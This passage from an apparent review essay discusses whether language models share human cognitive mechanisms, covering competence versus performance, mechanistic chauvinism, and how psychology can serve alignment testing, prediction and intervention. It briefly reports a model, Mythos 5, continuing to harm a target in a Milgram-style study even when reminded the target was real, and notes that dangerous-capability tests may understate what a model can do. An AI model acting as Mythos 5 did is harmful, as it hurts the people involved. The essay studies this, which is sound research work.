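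A match between a model's internals and a theory of human cognition can be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism if the model wasn't trained to produce it. For example, nobody trained attention heads to follow a theory of human recall. Even then, the likelihood ratio depends on how easily a different mechanism could fit the same theory, and that theory is flexible. The starting odds that the model shares the mechanism are also lower if the researcher defines the mechanism in more detail.

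In the top row, a failure to match would lower the probability that the model has the mechanism from 20% to about 3%. This figure is correct only if a model with the mechanism would nearly always match people, and there are several reasons why it might not.

### Hidden abilities and non-human methods

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes *competence*, a system's underlying ability to do a task, from *performance*, how well it does on a particular occasion. An anxious student may fail a test despite knowing the material. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because of how the question is worded.

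A model can be sensitive to grammar and still do badly when asked about it, because answering a question is an additional task. When researchers asked models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was better English, the models often did worse than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences.

Too little computation can also hide a model's ability. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars, who had to get larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", but with more steps it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

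An unfair comparison can also make models seem less like people than they are. In one study of complicated nested sentences, people did better than language models, but the people had received instructions and practice. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. Researchers need to give models and people comparable help before treating a model's failure as evidence of a different mechanism.

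Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks a real ability if it does a task differently from people. Competence depends on how widely a method works. A model with a general method for addition would be competent even if no person had ever added that way. Memorising a huge table of sums would not be enough, because the model would fail on sums outside the table.

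By this standard, a model can have an ability without having the human mechanism for it. Haiku can add to the extent that its method works on new numbers, even though that method is poor evidence of how people add. Millière and Rathkopf suggest starting with human abilities as a guide to what to look for, then revising those categories as researchers learn how models work.

### What this means for alignment

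Alignment researchers can use psychology to test models, to predict what they will do, or to explain their behaviour in a way that shows how to change it. These uses differ in what they require of the model's mechanism.

A psychology experiment can be a useful test of a language model even if the model and people don't share a mechanism. If a model recommends a different treatment when a doctor describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths instead of survivors, the doctor needs to know, whatever the cause. In *Machine Psychology* (2024), Hagendorff and colleagues argue that such experiments can reveal abilities and patterns of behaviour that ordinary performance benchmarks miss, and that the approach will become more valuable as models become more powerful and harder to understand. The experiments also work on models whose weights are private. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that applying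 methods designed for people to machines requires caution.

A test score is informative about a model only if the test is valid for models. The personality scores that Han and colleagues collected, for example, poorly predicted how the models would act. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities may also understate what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking test with a tight limit on its written reasoning may pass with a looser one.

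Research on people can predict a model's behaviour only if the same pattern holds in the model under the conditions that matter, although the cause may be different. Imitation may be enough for such predictions when the training text describes many similar situations. AI systems may also face many situations that no person has been in, such as working with thousands of copies of oneself, and imitation is a weaker basis for predictions about those.

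Even a close human precedent can mislead. Unlike Milgram's participants, Mythos 5 did not hold back when reminded that its target was real. Orr and colleagues suggest using Centaur's predictions where errors would not be dangerous, or where conditions are stable and little depends on extrapolation. The most serious alignment problems usually meet neither condition, because a mistake could be dangerous and the situation may be new.

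Using psychology to choose an intervention has the strictest requirement, because the model must share with humans the part of the mechanism that the intervention would change. Orr and colleagues say that a good theory should provide a basis for intervention and control as well as prediction. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) similarly argues that interpretable models are valuable because they let researchers explain why a result holds by describing how interventions would alter it.

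Suppose a model that gives financial advice is too loss averse. If its loss aversion came from something like the emotional reaction that some psychologists think causes it in people, developers would look for an internal reaction to losses and try to weaken it. If the model were copying reports about people, they would change the reports or reduce their influence. Yechiam and Tarabeih raised and lowered GPT-4o's loss aversion just by changing which paper was in its prompt, which nobody would have predicted from a theory of human emotion.

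A successful intervention does not always show that the mechanism is shared, because a model can also imitate how people react to interventions. For example, telling people to regulate their emotions reduces their loss aversion. The same instruction might reduce a model's loss aversion only because its training text describes people who followed such advice. Changing the model's internal activity or its training data is a better test, since the training text is unlikely to describe how people would respond to such changes.

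The sceptics' case is strongest for interventions. It is weaker against Hagendorff and colleagues, whose programme can reveal what models do without assuming that they do it the way people would. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves call comparisons with human answers necessary but not sufficient.

A safe model does not have to think like a person. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, a model could reliably refuse to help with attacks through a process unlike any human motive, as long as that process worked in new situations. But researchers would then have to study the model itself, rather than rely on human psychology, to work out when it would stop refusing.
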